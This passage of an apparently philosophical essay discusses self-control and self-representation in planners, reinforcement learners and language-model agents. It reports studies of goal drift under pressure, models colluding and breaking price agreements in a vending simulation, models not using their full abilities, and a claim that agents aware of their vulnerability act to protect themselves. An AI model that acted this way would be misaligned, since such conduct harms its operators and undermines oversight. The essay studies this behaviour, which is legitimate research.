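A program does need to predict its own choices if its preferences are going to change. The economist Robert Strotz discussed this problem in 1955. Economists now distinguish naive planners, who ignore the change, from sophisticated ones, who allow for it. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built both kinds in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), using the hyperbolic discount curve that makes pigeons' preferences reverse. The naive planner, Alice, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, but passes a donut store on the way and goes in. The sophisticated planner, Beth, takes a longer route that avoids the store.

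For example, suppose k is 1 per step, the donut is worth 4 and the cafe is worth 10. The short route reaches the donut store after 3 steps and the cafe after 5. The long route reaches the cafe after 7 steps.

| Value as seen from | Donut | Cafe, short route | Cafe, long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| the start | 1.00 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| the donut store | 4.00 | 3.33 | – |

At the start, Alice compares 1.67 for the short route with 1.25 for the long one and takes the short route, expecting to walk past the store. Beth works out that at the store she would compare 4 with 3.33 and choose the donut. The short route would therefore get her only a donut, which is worth 1 to her at the start, so the long route is better.

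The two planners differ in a single term in the formulas of Evans and colleagues. Alice's program predicts her choice at the store using delays counted from the start, while Beth's resets the delay to zero, as it will be when she gets there. Both programs contain a model of their own later choices, but only Beth's is accurate.

Beth can avoid a donut store on her first visit, a case the pigeon experiments left open because the pigeons could have learned from past trials to commit themselves. The prediction "short route, donut" is enough to make her take the detour, but to reach it without experience or advice, her program has to apply its own rule for choosing to a situation it is not yet in. This is good evidence for the some-forms thesis if the required grade of self-representation is a model of one's own later choices. It counts against versions that require the concept of "I" or a self-image,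 because Beth's program has neither.

This foresight doesn't make Beth better at resisting temptation. If there were no long route, she would skip the cafe and go straight for a donut, unless the cafe were so good that she could predict she would walk past the store. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) makes a similar point about sophisticated planners, which know about their bias but still favour their present selves.

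A detour is also weak evidence of self-prediction. When Evans and colleagues showed 120 people either Alice's route or Beth's, those who saw Beth's mostly explained it as avoiding temptation. But a learner that had often ended up at the donut store might take the same route without predicting its own behavior.

An experiment from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) shows how a program can allow for its own weakness without predicting it. The program can walk to a gold coin worth 50 points and, on the way, can drink a flask of whisky worth 5. The whisky makes about nine in ten of its later moves random, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, and ignoring any other effects of delay, drinking the whisky lowers the program's total reward if it delays the gold by more than about a dozen steps.

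The Q-learning version of the program drank the whisky. It calculates its estimates as if it will make the best move at the next square, which is no longer true once it has drunk. Another version used a rule called Sarsa, which uses the estimate for the move the program actually makes at the next square instead of the best estimate there. The wasted moves lowered its estimate for drinking, and it learned to avoid the flask. The Q-learning version also quickly learned to avoid the flask if its updates covered three moves instead of one.

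Neither change gave the program a model of itself. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) uses a variant in which the whisky causes something outside the program to replace most of its moves with random ones, without changing the program's settings. Sarsa should avoid the whisky in both versions, since its estimates don't depend on whether the random moves come from the program or from outside it.

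### Agents that leave themselves out of the picture

A self-model may also help a program avoid damage to itself. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game and never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can affect him. Emmy lives inside the world she acts on, is made of the same material, and can be changed by it.

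The best-known theoretical model of an ideal reinforcement learner, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, is like Alexei. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that AIXI treats its way of choosing actions as fixed, whatever happens in the environment. If such an agent controlled a robot, its model would not include the possibility that a hammer blow to the robot's computer could change how it chooses.

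AIXI can't easily learn this from experience either. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that in a risky environment, AIXI becomes more and more confident that it is safe, because it only ever observes histories in which it has survived. Suppose an agent starts out thinking it is equally likely to be in a safe world or in one that has a 10 per cent chance of killing it at each step. If it is still running after 20 steps, it should put the probability of the safe world at 89 per cent, even if it has just been lucky. An agent that knew it was built like other robots could learn about the danger by seeing them break.

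But a program needs a self-model only for damage that comes without warning. Pain teaches animals to avoid most injuries before they become fatal, and a penalty for small knocks could do the same for a robot. Adding a self-model can also have unwanted effects. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), agents that take their own vulnerability into account will act to protect themselves, whether or not their designers intended it.

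Reasoning about oneself can also go wrong. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that chooses between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill by searching for proofs about what its own program will do. If the agent will take the five, then the sentence "if it takes the ten, it gets nothing" is true in logic, because the "if" part is false. Given enough time, the agent can prove this sentence using Löb's theorem, and it then takes the five because of that proof. Beth avoids the problem because she predicts only her later choices and treats the present one as open.

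Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. They prove that, for some sequences of actions, the agent fails to learn a world in which every reply repeats the agent's last action. They don't know whether it would ever choose such a sequence.

### Do many-step goals require a self-model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that some agents must contain a model of their environment. Their theorem covers agents that can pursue many different goals, each consisting of up to n sub-goals, with a success rate close enough to the best possible. From such an agent's choices alone, one can work out the probability P that a given action in a given situation leads to a given result. The error is at most

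√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's success rate falls short of the best possible. If P is 0.7, n is 101 and the agent never falls short, the error is at most 0.065. If its success rate can be half the best possible, the limit rises to 0.092.

The proof has the agent choose between bets. Suppose a door opens on 70 per cent of attempts. For its next 100 attempts, the agent can aim for the door to open at most r times or more than r times. A good agent chooses "more than r" when r is small and switches when r reaches about 70. The switching point shows how often the door opens, so the agent's way of choosing must contain that information.

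Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action doesn't need such a model. It can know which action works best without knowing how often that action works.

The theorem doesn't guarantee a self-model. The model it does guarantee predicts what would follow from an action, but not which action the agent will take. The action is an input from outside the model, like Alexei's button presses in the video game. A robot's battery or damaged arm would be part of the model if it affected what the robot's actions achieve, so an agent of this kind may well need something like a body map. But the agent may not use even this model to plan, because the theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain the information in it.

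The theorem also doesn't apply to every program that plans. AlphaZero pursues one goal, winning the game it was trained on, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to those that observe only part of their environment, but the model it recovers is still a model of the environment.

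The conclusion could change with a different definition of "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for many things, including models that predict future observations and actions together. Such a model would predict the agent's own behaviour, but the theorem doesn't show that capable agents must have one.

### Distant goals without pride

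Steven Byrnes thinks pride sustains most long human projects, but he expects future AI to carry out such projects without it. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he argues that reinforcement learners will lack anything like Approval Reward unless programmers build it in, which nobody yet knows how to do. They would pursue distant goals simply because they have preferences about the future. He makes an exception for language models, which pick up some of the human pattern by imitating people.

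AlphaZero supports part of this prediction. It plays for a win many moves away, and nothing in it corresponds to pride or a self-image. When a reader suggested that sophisticated AI need not be a ruthless maximiser, Byrnes gave AlphaZero as an example of a ruthless maximiser. But it plays a game with fixed rules and can practise as many times as needed, which a person trying to become a doctor cannot do.

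Byrnes says that the 18-year-old who plans to become a doctor can't be relying on ordinary discounting. A program that took one step a day would need a γ of about 0.99987 to give half weight to a reward 15 years away. Byrnes attributes her motivation to pride instead. But AlphaZero's network can immediately assign a value to a new position, based on what it learned from other positions. Perhaps a person can value an unfamiliar step towards a distant result in the same way, in which case pride would be less necessary than Byrnes thinks.

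A system without pride might still represent itself. Byrnes expects that an AI that wants something to happen next week will also want to keep that goal until then, since otherwise it might stop working towards it. To plan for this, the AI would have to represent itself as lasting through time and as having goals that could change. So even if his prediction is right, the AI would lack only an evaluative self-image.

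### Self-control or only foresight?

The corridor program meets Beran's three conditions for self-control. It has two options, both have value for it, and the one it prefers takes longer. If this is self-control, the all-forms thesis is false even if it requires only the most modest self-representation, because the program has no representation of itself.

The obvious objection is that the program has nothing to control, since it just compares 5.9 with 1 and takes the larger number. If the single point stayed within reach at every step, the task would be delay maintenance, but waiting would still only get easier as the value of going on rose to 6.56, 7.29 and so on. The program would therefore take the small reward at the outset or never. The dogs Bonnie and Ellie showed a similar pattern when they gave up early in a trial, and that didn't seem to be a reason to deny them self-control.

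AlphaZero is a worse example than the corridor program. It gets no reward until the game ends, so it gives up no immediate reward when it sacrifices a queen. When its search rejects a capture that its network suggested, it is correcting a first guess at the best move rather than resisting an impulse. MuZero playing Atari games is a better example, because it scores points during the game and can pass some up to score more later.

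Byrnes expects an AI with two conflicting desires to divide its time between them, without the inner battles that people have. If self-control requires such a battle, this AI would never exercise self-control, however far ahead it planned.

However, a program can contain a conflict. Kurth-Nelson and Redish proposed a system for pigeons that acts on the average estimate of many learners. Suppose this system is in the corridor, with the learners' discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1. The 63 per cent of learners with γ below 0.63 would take the single point. But the patient learners value the 10 points so highly that the average is 10/6, or 1.67, and the system walks on. Most of its learners favour the immediate reward when the system passes it up, and no part of the system represents the whole. Anyone who denies that this is self-control has to explain what more an impulse is than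 a part of the system that favours the smaller reward, and then show that dogs and people have impulses in that sense.

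## Language-model agents on long tasks

Unlike the corridor program and AlphaZero, which have no word for themselves, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing and uses "I" fluently. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools and running it in a loop, so that it acts, reads the result and acts again. Such an agent can write "I will wait for the delivery before restocking". It may have picked up the phrase from people, and the phrase may do nothing to keep it waiting, so this may not be a case of S(X), even though it looks like a clear one.

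### How an agent keeps to a goal

At every step, the model works from its context, the text that contains its instructions, its earlier actions and their results. The instructions usually come first, in the system prompt. The written goal therefore remains available to the agent throughout the task, though the agent can still fail to act on it.

On very long tasks, the context fills up. The online summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* describes a test in which agents run a vending business and software trims their context at about 69,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The agents can write notes and set reminders to make up for what they lose.

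| What keeps the agent on course | Example | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "minimise the fund's emissions" | the task |
| Assigned role | "you are a portfolio manager" | the agent |
| Plan | measure the blocks, then stack them | the task |
| Note or reminder | "cola arrives on Tuesday" | the task |
| Progress check | has the fund reached $5 billion? | the task |
| Check on its own conduct | "have I been ignoring emissions?" | the agent |

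Most of these are about the task. Instructions often contain the word "your", but a single agent with a single set of instructions doesn't need that word, just as the Z-landers don't need "here". It becomes useful when several agents share a conversation and each has to identify which instructions are its own.

### How long the tasks are

The evaluation nonprofit METR measures the length of a task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a horizon of about 3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February. In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an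 early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its tasks.

These figures are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the rate of improvement hardly changes under different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

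METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report on in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

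Results from everyday work are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight, up from 23 and 13 per cent in March.

A time horizon is a poor measure of self-control. It is based on how long tasks take humans, so it doesn't show how long the agent kept working. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real work, including that few of the tasks involve scarce resources or penalize mistakes. A typical coding task also doesn't offer a smaller reward for stopping early. The measure counts a failure the same way whether the agent lost track of its goal or didn't know how to fix the bug.

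### Losing an aim under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested more directly for goal drift, their term for an agent losing its aim. They put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set one goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies the fund owned. News articles and emails then pushed the agent towards another goal, such as profit, without telling it to switch.

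The drift score is the drop, under this pressure, in the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. The drift nearly disappeared when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that the agent should spend its whole budget on it and ignore the other goal.

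In a second test, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, notice that it had, and return to its original goal of cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after 64 simulated quarters of pursuing profit, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought the right shares after the switch back but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones it already had.

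To find out why agents drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the detour with an equally long message that repeated one token. This caused much less drift, so the distance from the original instructions can't be the main reason. They then kept the detour but replaced the agents' replies with random strings, and the agents drifted more as the number of these replies grew. The agents seem to imitate whatever their context shows them doing. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not significant.

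*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models. All of them kept to the goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. When they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and usually increased it. Across the trading experiments, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. In a second setting, where agents decided the order in which emergency-room patients were seen, most models recovered, so the problem depends a good deal on the task.

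Like the commuter in Ainslie's account, a trading agent that has lapsed once is more likely to lapse again, but the agent can do so without thinking about itself. It can continue a series of trades without representing who made them. In the takeover experiment, GPT-4o mini had made the earlier trades, and an agent that could tell its own past choices from another model's might disregard them. One could test this by labelling the trades as a predecessor's in half the runs.

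Menon and colleagues also replaced the profit goal in the system prompt with the emissions goal partway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept making profits. The researchers count this as drift because the agents ignored their current instructions, but one could equally call it loyalty to the original goal. These tests measure obedience to the current prompt, so the agents resemble the dog told to stay more than the woman saving for a car. The emails also don't offer the agent a smaller, earlier reward.

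Two results bear on whether thoughts about itself help an agent resist drift, but neither settles the question. GPT-5-mini stopped drifting after a takeover when the prompt made explicit that the budget included shares the fund already held, a clarification about the task alone. When Arike and colleagues asked the agents at the end of a run what goal they were following, the answers matched their conduct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, whereas GPT-4o mini did in most runs. But the agents could have inferred the answer from the record of their trades, as any other reader could.

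### Running a vending machine

In Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), a model runs a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying fees. The model has to spend money on stock now to earn more later, so the task at least involves delayed rewards. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the business well. In its shortest, which lasted about 18 simulated days, it treated orders as delivered before they had arrived, failed to restock the machine, searched for a support team that didn't exist, and announced that it was closing the business. It later sent an emergency email complaining that it was still being charged fees.

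The paper describes the model as "stressed", in quotation marks. The trouble began with a false belief about a delivery and involved no temptation. A note reading "order due Tuesday, check before restocking" might have prevented it, and that note would not need to mention the model.

The second version of Vending-Bench runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives an estimate of about $63,000 for a strong human strategy, several times what the best models make. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a competitive version in which Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. This would be a failure of self-control if the model gave in to the prospect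 of quick sales, but not if it had planned to undercut its rivals all along. The sales figures would look the same in both cases.

*AutoVend* (2026) gives agents a network of machines to manage over a long task, where every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple program that follows fixed stock-control rules, even though they could talk about themselves and the program couldn't. The program's rules represent stock and costs, but not the program itself.

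### Do models try as hard as they can?

An agent that does badly may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with a measure of goal-directedness:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the agent's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result it would get if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks. If the agent's tower would average 15 cm with random choices and 18 cm with full use of its abilities, and it averages 17 cm, the agent scores 2/3. Even a clumsy agent scores 1 if it makes full use of the abilities it has.

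Testing each ability separately gives an estimate of R*. In the tower task, the agent can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent. For an 8 cm block that is 0.8 cm, and averaging 16 measurements reduces it to 0.2 cm. Every model measured each block fewer times when it needed the heights for a tower than when its only task was to find one block's height. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

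This task comes closer to self-control than the trading simulation does, because the agent can either build now from rough measurements or measure for longer and build a taller tower. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then went ahead without them, writing "for now, I'll proceed". A person who did this would seem weak-willed. This is only one transcript, but it shows that a model can express S(X) without S(X) affecting what it does.

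However, Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short. The model may then have been acting on a preference for finishing quickly, much as an animal that eats early may have good reason to. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could do. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date.

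Better scores would not show what a model is aiming at. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system might follow instructions because doing so happens to serve some other aim. The paper therefore examines internal representations as well as behaviour.

### Would a language model rather wait?

Several groups have given language models the same choices between sums of money that psychologists give people. *CogBench* (2024) uses an existing human questionnaire. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) found that GPT was more patient in languages that weakly mark the future tense than in languages that strongly mark it. The economist Keith Chen reported a similar difference among human speakers in 2013.

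The obvious explanation is that the model repeats human patterns. It has read many passages that praise patience, explain interest rates or express regret about spending savings. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), researchers asked a model why it had switched from the sooner reward to the later one. In one reply, the model cited what "humans tend to" value, and in another it mentioned hyperbolic discounting. Neither reply shows that the model has a discount rate of its own.

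An agent that discounts future rewards and has stable preferences should choose the later reward more often as the extra money increases and less often as the delay grows. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested did not follow this pattern, including several that reason in writing before they answer. The dogs Bonnie and Ellie did better, waiting longer for larger pieces of chicken.

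*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) looks for temporal preference inside a model. It uses activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run into another to see whether the model's choice changes. This could show that a particular internal state affects the choice, which a questionnaire cannot do. But the study uses single forced choices because they separate preference from effort, attention and planning. The children at the Bing school had to manage their attention to keep waiting, so even a clear result would apply only to delay choice and not to delay maintenance.

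K.C. may have answered questions about money from general knowledge, and language models have far more general knowledge than he did. They also receive no money and face no delay. In a better test, the agent would have to give up something it uses in order to wait. For example, it could use its limited tokens on a quick, poor answer to one question or save them for a later question worth more points. The first question would stay open the whole time.

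### What models know about themselves

Other studies test whether a model's statements about itself are true, and whether it has better access to the facts than an outsider. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) summarises two of them. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour without describing it, and the models could then describe it themselves. One trained on insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure". Binder and colleagues found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could, even when the other models had trained on records of that behaviour.

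The second result suggests that a model has information about itself that an observer lacks. But a language model might predict everyone's answers by working out its own, just as AlphaZero predicts its opponent's moves by working out what it would play itself. The model would then be unusually accurate about itself without representing itself as different from anyone else. To rule this out, one would have to check whether it predicts different answers for itself and another model when their answers do differ.

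In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried to test introspection by adding the pattern of activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's internal state and asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes did, and could name the concept. It did so before the concept had appeared in its writing, so it can't have inferred the answer from reading its own words. Anthropic put the success rate at only about 20 per cent, even with the best settings.

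These results call for caution because the prompt had told the model that someone might inject thoughts, which could encourage it to talk about injected thoughts, although trials without an injection help control for this. Lindsey himself says that some of the detail, such as the description of the thought as "overly intense", may be embellishment. Noticing an unusual state at one moment also falls far short of having a sense of oneself as lasting through time.

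Self-knowledge of the kind Betley found may also take very little to produce. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, induced it with the smallest possible version of a standard add-on for retraining a model. They reproduced most of the effect by adding a single fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to the model's activity. The representations for different tasks were independent. This looks more like several separate facts about the model's habits than one self-concept that the model uses.

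### Joining the two questions

None of these experiments changes what a model represents about itself and then measures how well it keeps a long-term aim. The goal-drift studies change the pressure on the model and the record of its past actions, while the self-knowledge studies test whether the model's descriptions of itself are accurate. Existing methods would allow an experiment that combines the two approaches.

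1. Train an agent to give in to complaints from stakeholders, and confirm that it can describe this tendency.
2. Use a steering vector to weaken the description while leaving the tendency in place.
3. Run both versions in the trading simulation, with a chance at the outset to write a reminder or block later trades.
4. Give a third version the same warning about the task alone, such as "complaints will arrive, and the goal will still be low emissions".

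If the agent that can describe its weakness protects itself and the other two don't, its self-representation contributes to that protection. If the third agent does just as well, X is enough. The comparison also needs a control in which researchers apply an unrelated vector of the same strength. If drift rises from 0.1 to 0.4 both when they weaken the self-description and when they apply the unrelated vector, the agent may simply have become worse at trading.

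The second step would be the hardest. In Bozoukov's experiments, one vector accounted for nearly all the behaviour the model had learned, so removing such a vector from the agent might remove its tendency to give in to complaints along with its description of that tendency. The agent would then stick to its goal better without the self-description, because it would no longer have that tendency to resist.

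## When a system counts as pursuing aims of its own

Even if thinking about itself helps a trading agent keep its emissions low, that aim may still belong to whoever wrote the prompt. The dog Ellie, by contrast, seems to have waited for the bigger piece of chicken because she wanted it. Philosophers disagree about what makes an aim a system's own. Some require the system to reflect on what it wants, while others consider only how it learns or responds to results.

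### Desires about desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguishes wanting to do something from wanting to have a certain desire. He uses the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that determines one's actions. Frankfurt counts only creatures with such volitions as persons. He calls the others wantons, including very young children and all non-human animals that have desires.

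Frankfurt illustrates the difference with two drug addicts. One hates his addiction, fights every craving and always loses. The other has the same cravings and may also want to abstain, but doesn't care which desire he acts on. Only the first is a person in Frankfurt's sense.

Wantons may still have self-control. Frankfurt says that a wanton can deliberate, and that a competing desire can make it put off acting. Ellie could therefore be a wanton and still wait ten minutes. The unwilling addict has a second-order volition but can't hold back. So Frankfurt's account doesn't support the thesis that every exercise of self-control requires self-representation.

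Beth, the program that takes a detour to avoid a donut store, is also a wanton, because she only ranks outcomes and has no preference about which desire should move her. Her case is less obvious because she takes into account a desire she will have later.

But a second-order volition is itself only a desire. If the unwilling addict is a bystander to his craving, he may also be a bystander to his wish to be rid of it. Gary Watson raised this problem in "Free Agency" (1975), and Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, writes of dilemmas that Frankfurt imposed on himself. Adding a third-order desire only moves the problem up a level. Frankfurt replies that a person can commit himself to a desire so decisively that no further question arises. This stops the regress, but it makes the commitment matter more than the number of levels, and a dog can presumably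 want chicken without reservation.

Watson distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without thinking it would be at all good to do so. If our own aims are the ones we value, the woman saving for a car has to judge that the car is worth having, but she doesn't need a desire about her desires. Her judgement is about the car, so Watson's view requires less self-representation than Frankfurt's.

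Scanlon observes that Frankfurt's early articles are about when a desire is a person's own in the way that moral appraisal requires, whereas his later ones describe an ideal of psychological health. A creature could fall well short of that ideal and still have aims.

### Stepping back from an impulse

Christine Korsgaard thinks that animals act, and don't merely react. Kohler (2021) explains that on her view every action involves an incentive and a principle, and that an animal's principles are its instincts. When a dog eats a sausage, the sausage is the incentive, and the dog's instincts make eating it the appropriate response. If the sight of the sausage caused the eating directly, the dog would merely be reacting to what it perceived.

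Korsgaard writes in *Interacting with Animals* (2011) that, as far as she knows, only humans can ask whether an incentive is a good reason to act. She calls this reflective distance. A frightened animal sees a threat and runs, without necessarily knowing that it is afraid. A person who knows she is afraid can ask whether her fear justifies running. Korsgaard calls this ability reason and distinguishes it from intelligence, the ability to learn about causes and effects and use that knowledge. In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality* (2010), she describes normative self-government as the capacity to be moved by the thought that one ought to do something.

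Ellie used intelligence when she judged that a piece eight times as large was worth the wait. AlphaZero's search is also closer to intelligence than to reason, since it looks for moves that lead to a win without evaluating whether winning is worthwhile.

According to Kohler, Korsgaard holds that a human in grave danger can resist the temptation to hide, fight or run, and that other animals cannot. The dog Ellie seems to be a counterexample, since she resisted eating food that was in her mouth. Korsgaard could reply that one incentive outweighed another, and that Ellie never asked whether her hunger was a reason to eat. That may be true, but then resisting temptation does not distinguish humans from dogs.

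Korsgaard recognises several degrees of self-consciousness. She suggests that a tiger that stays downwind of its prey has a rudimentary form, because it locates itself in relation to the prey. But the tiger would need only the information "prey upwind", which is agent-relative but doesn't represent the tiger itself. Reflective distance clearly requires more, because someone who asks "Should my fear move me?" is thinking about herself.

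### Plans that settle a question

Michael Bratman, who criticised Ainslie's idea of treating today's choice as a test case, bases his account of human agency on planning. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argues that an intention is more than a strong desire because it settles what to do. Once the woman intends to buy a car, she has to work out how to pay for it. She rules out a holiday that would use up the money, and she doesn't reconsider the car every time she passes a restaurant.

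Suppose someone has a 5 per cent chance of giving up a plan each time she reconsiders it. If she reconsiders it every month for two years, her chance of sticking to it is 0.95²⁴, or about 29 per cent. If she reconsiders it only twice, her chance is about 90 per cent.

It is unclear how much an intention has to represent the person who has it. The sentence "I intend to buy a car" is grammatically about my own buying. The philosopher John Searle argued that an intention also refers to itself, because its content is that this very intention should cause the action. But the roles Bratman gives intentions seem to require neither reference to oneself nor reference to the intention. An intention with the content "car, by next summer" can lead the woman to look for money and drop the holiday, as long as all the plans she keeps track of are her own. If she also keeps track of her husband's plans,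 she has to represent whose are whose, because she can cancel her own holiday but can only ask him to cancel his.

Ellie kept to her choice, but nobody tested whether she would work out missing steps or reject an option that conflicted with it. AlphaZero makes a new choice at every move. It follows up a queen sacrifice because it still rates the follow-up as the best move, not because it committed to a plan earlier.

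Some philosophers, including Chandra Sripada, think that pursuing a goal over time is just a series of decisions about what to do next. That may be all AlphaZero needs, since its preference for winning doesn't change as the end of the game approaches. But if a person's preferences reverse as a temptation such as a restaurant meal gets closer, deciding afresh every evening could lead them to eat out each time. This is a good reason to think that settled plans have an effect beyond that of the separate decisions, at least in people.

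### Treating something as if it had aims

All three accounts start from adult humans. Pacherie (2026) argues in *Agency* that starting from intentional action makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency says that beings incapable of intentional action can apparently be genuine agents.

Daniel Dennett's account requires no reflection. We take what he calls the intentional stance when we predict what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. If this works reliably, he holds, the thing has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters. One of his examples is a chess program that seemed to think it should get its queen out early, although nothing in the program represented that aim.

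The strategy works well for Ellie and AlphaZero. It also works for the corridor program, which walks past 1 point to get 10, but it adds little there because we could just read the program's table of estimates.

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Its behaviour would fit the intentional stance, but it seems to have no intelligence. Dennett answers that a table of that size is impossible. He also argues that the patterns we find through the intentional stance are real, and that someone who predicted human behaviour atom by atom would miss them. This second argument answers the objection that goals exist only in an observer's interpretation. But it doesn't establish whose goal a system is pursuing, since the stance works equally well for a trading agent that adopts whatever aim its prompt gives it.

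### Spoiling the reward

Psychologists have a more specific test for goal-directed action, called outcome devaluation. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food while another kind arrived whatever the rats did. They then fed the rats one of the foods and gave them an injection that made them ill. When the rats could press the lever again, it delivered no food, so they couldn't learn anything new about what pressing led to. Rats that had learned to dislike the food they had worked for pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike the free food. The rats that pressed less seem to have combined two facts, that pressing brought this food and that the food was now bad.

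The corridor program fails this test. Suppose its programmers remove the 10 points and put the program on the last square, where it takes the last action and receives nothing. Its estimate for that action falls to 0, but its estimate for setting off is still 5.9. Each walk corrects the estimate for only one earlier action, so the program walks the corridor five more times without reward before it takes the single point instead. A program that looked ahead with an accurate model of the corridor would take the single point immediately.

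AlphaZero would do somewhat better. If its programmers changed the rules so that delivering checkmate lost the game, its search would avoid any checkmate it found. But its network would still give high ratings to positions that used to lead to a win.

Nobody gave Ellie this test, but it could help show whether a dog that holds a stay is waiting for a reward or just obeying. An experimenter could train a dog to hold a stay for sausage, let it eat sausage until it lost interest, and then test the stay without giving it any. If the dog got up sooner than a dog that had eaten its fill of another food, the sausage was part of its reason for staying.

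A rat can pass an outcome devaluation test without representing itself, since it only needs to represent that the lever brings pellets and that the pellets are bad. The test may still be too strict as a test of agency. Adams found in 1982 that rats trained for much longer kept pressing the lever after the food had become unpleasant. People have similar habits, and someone who drives to her old office on her day off is still an agent. But the test applies to a particular action, so it can show that her trip was a habit without implying that she has no goals.

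### Goals that come from learning

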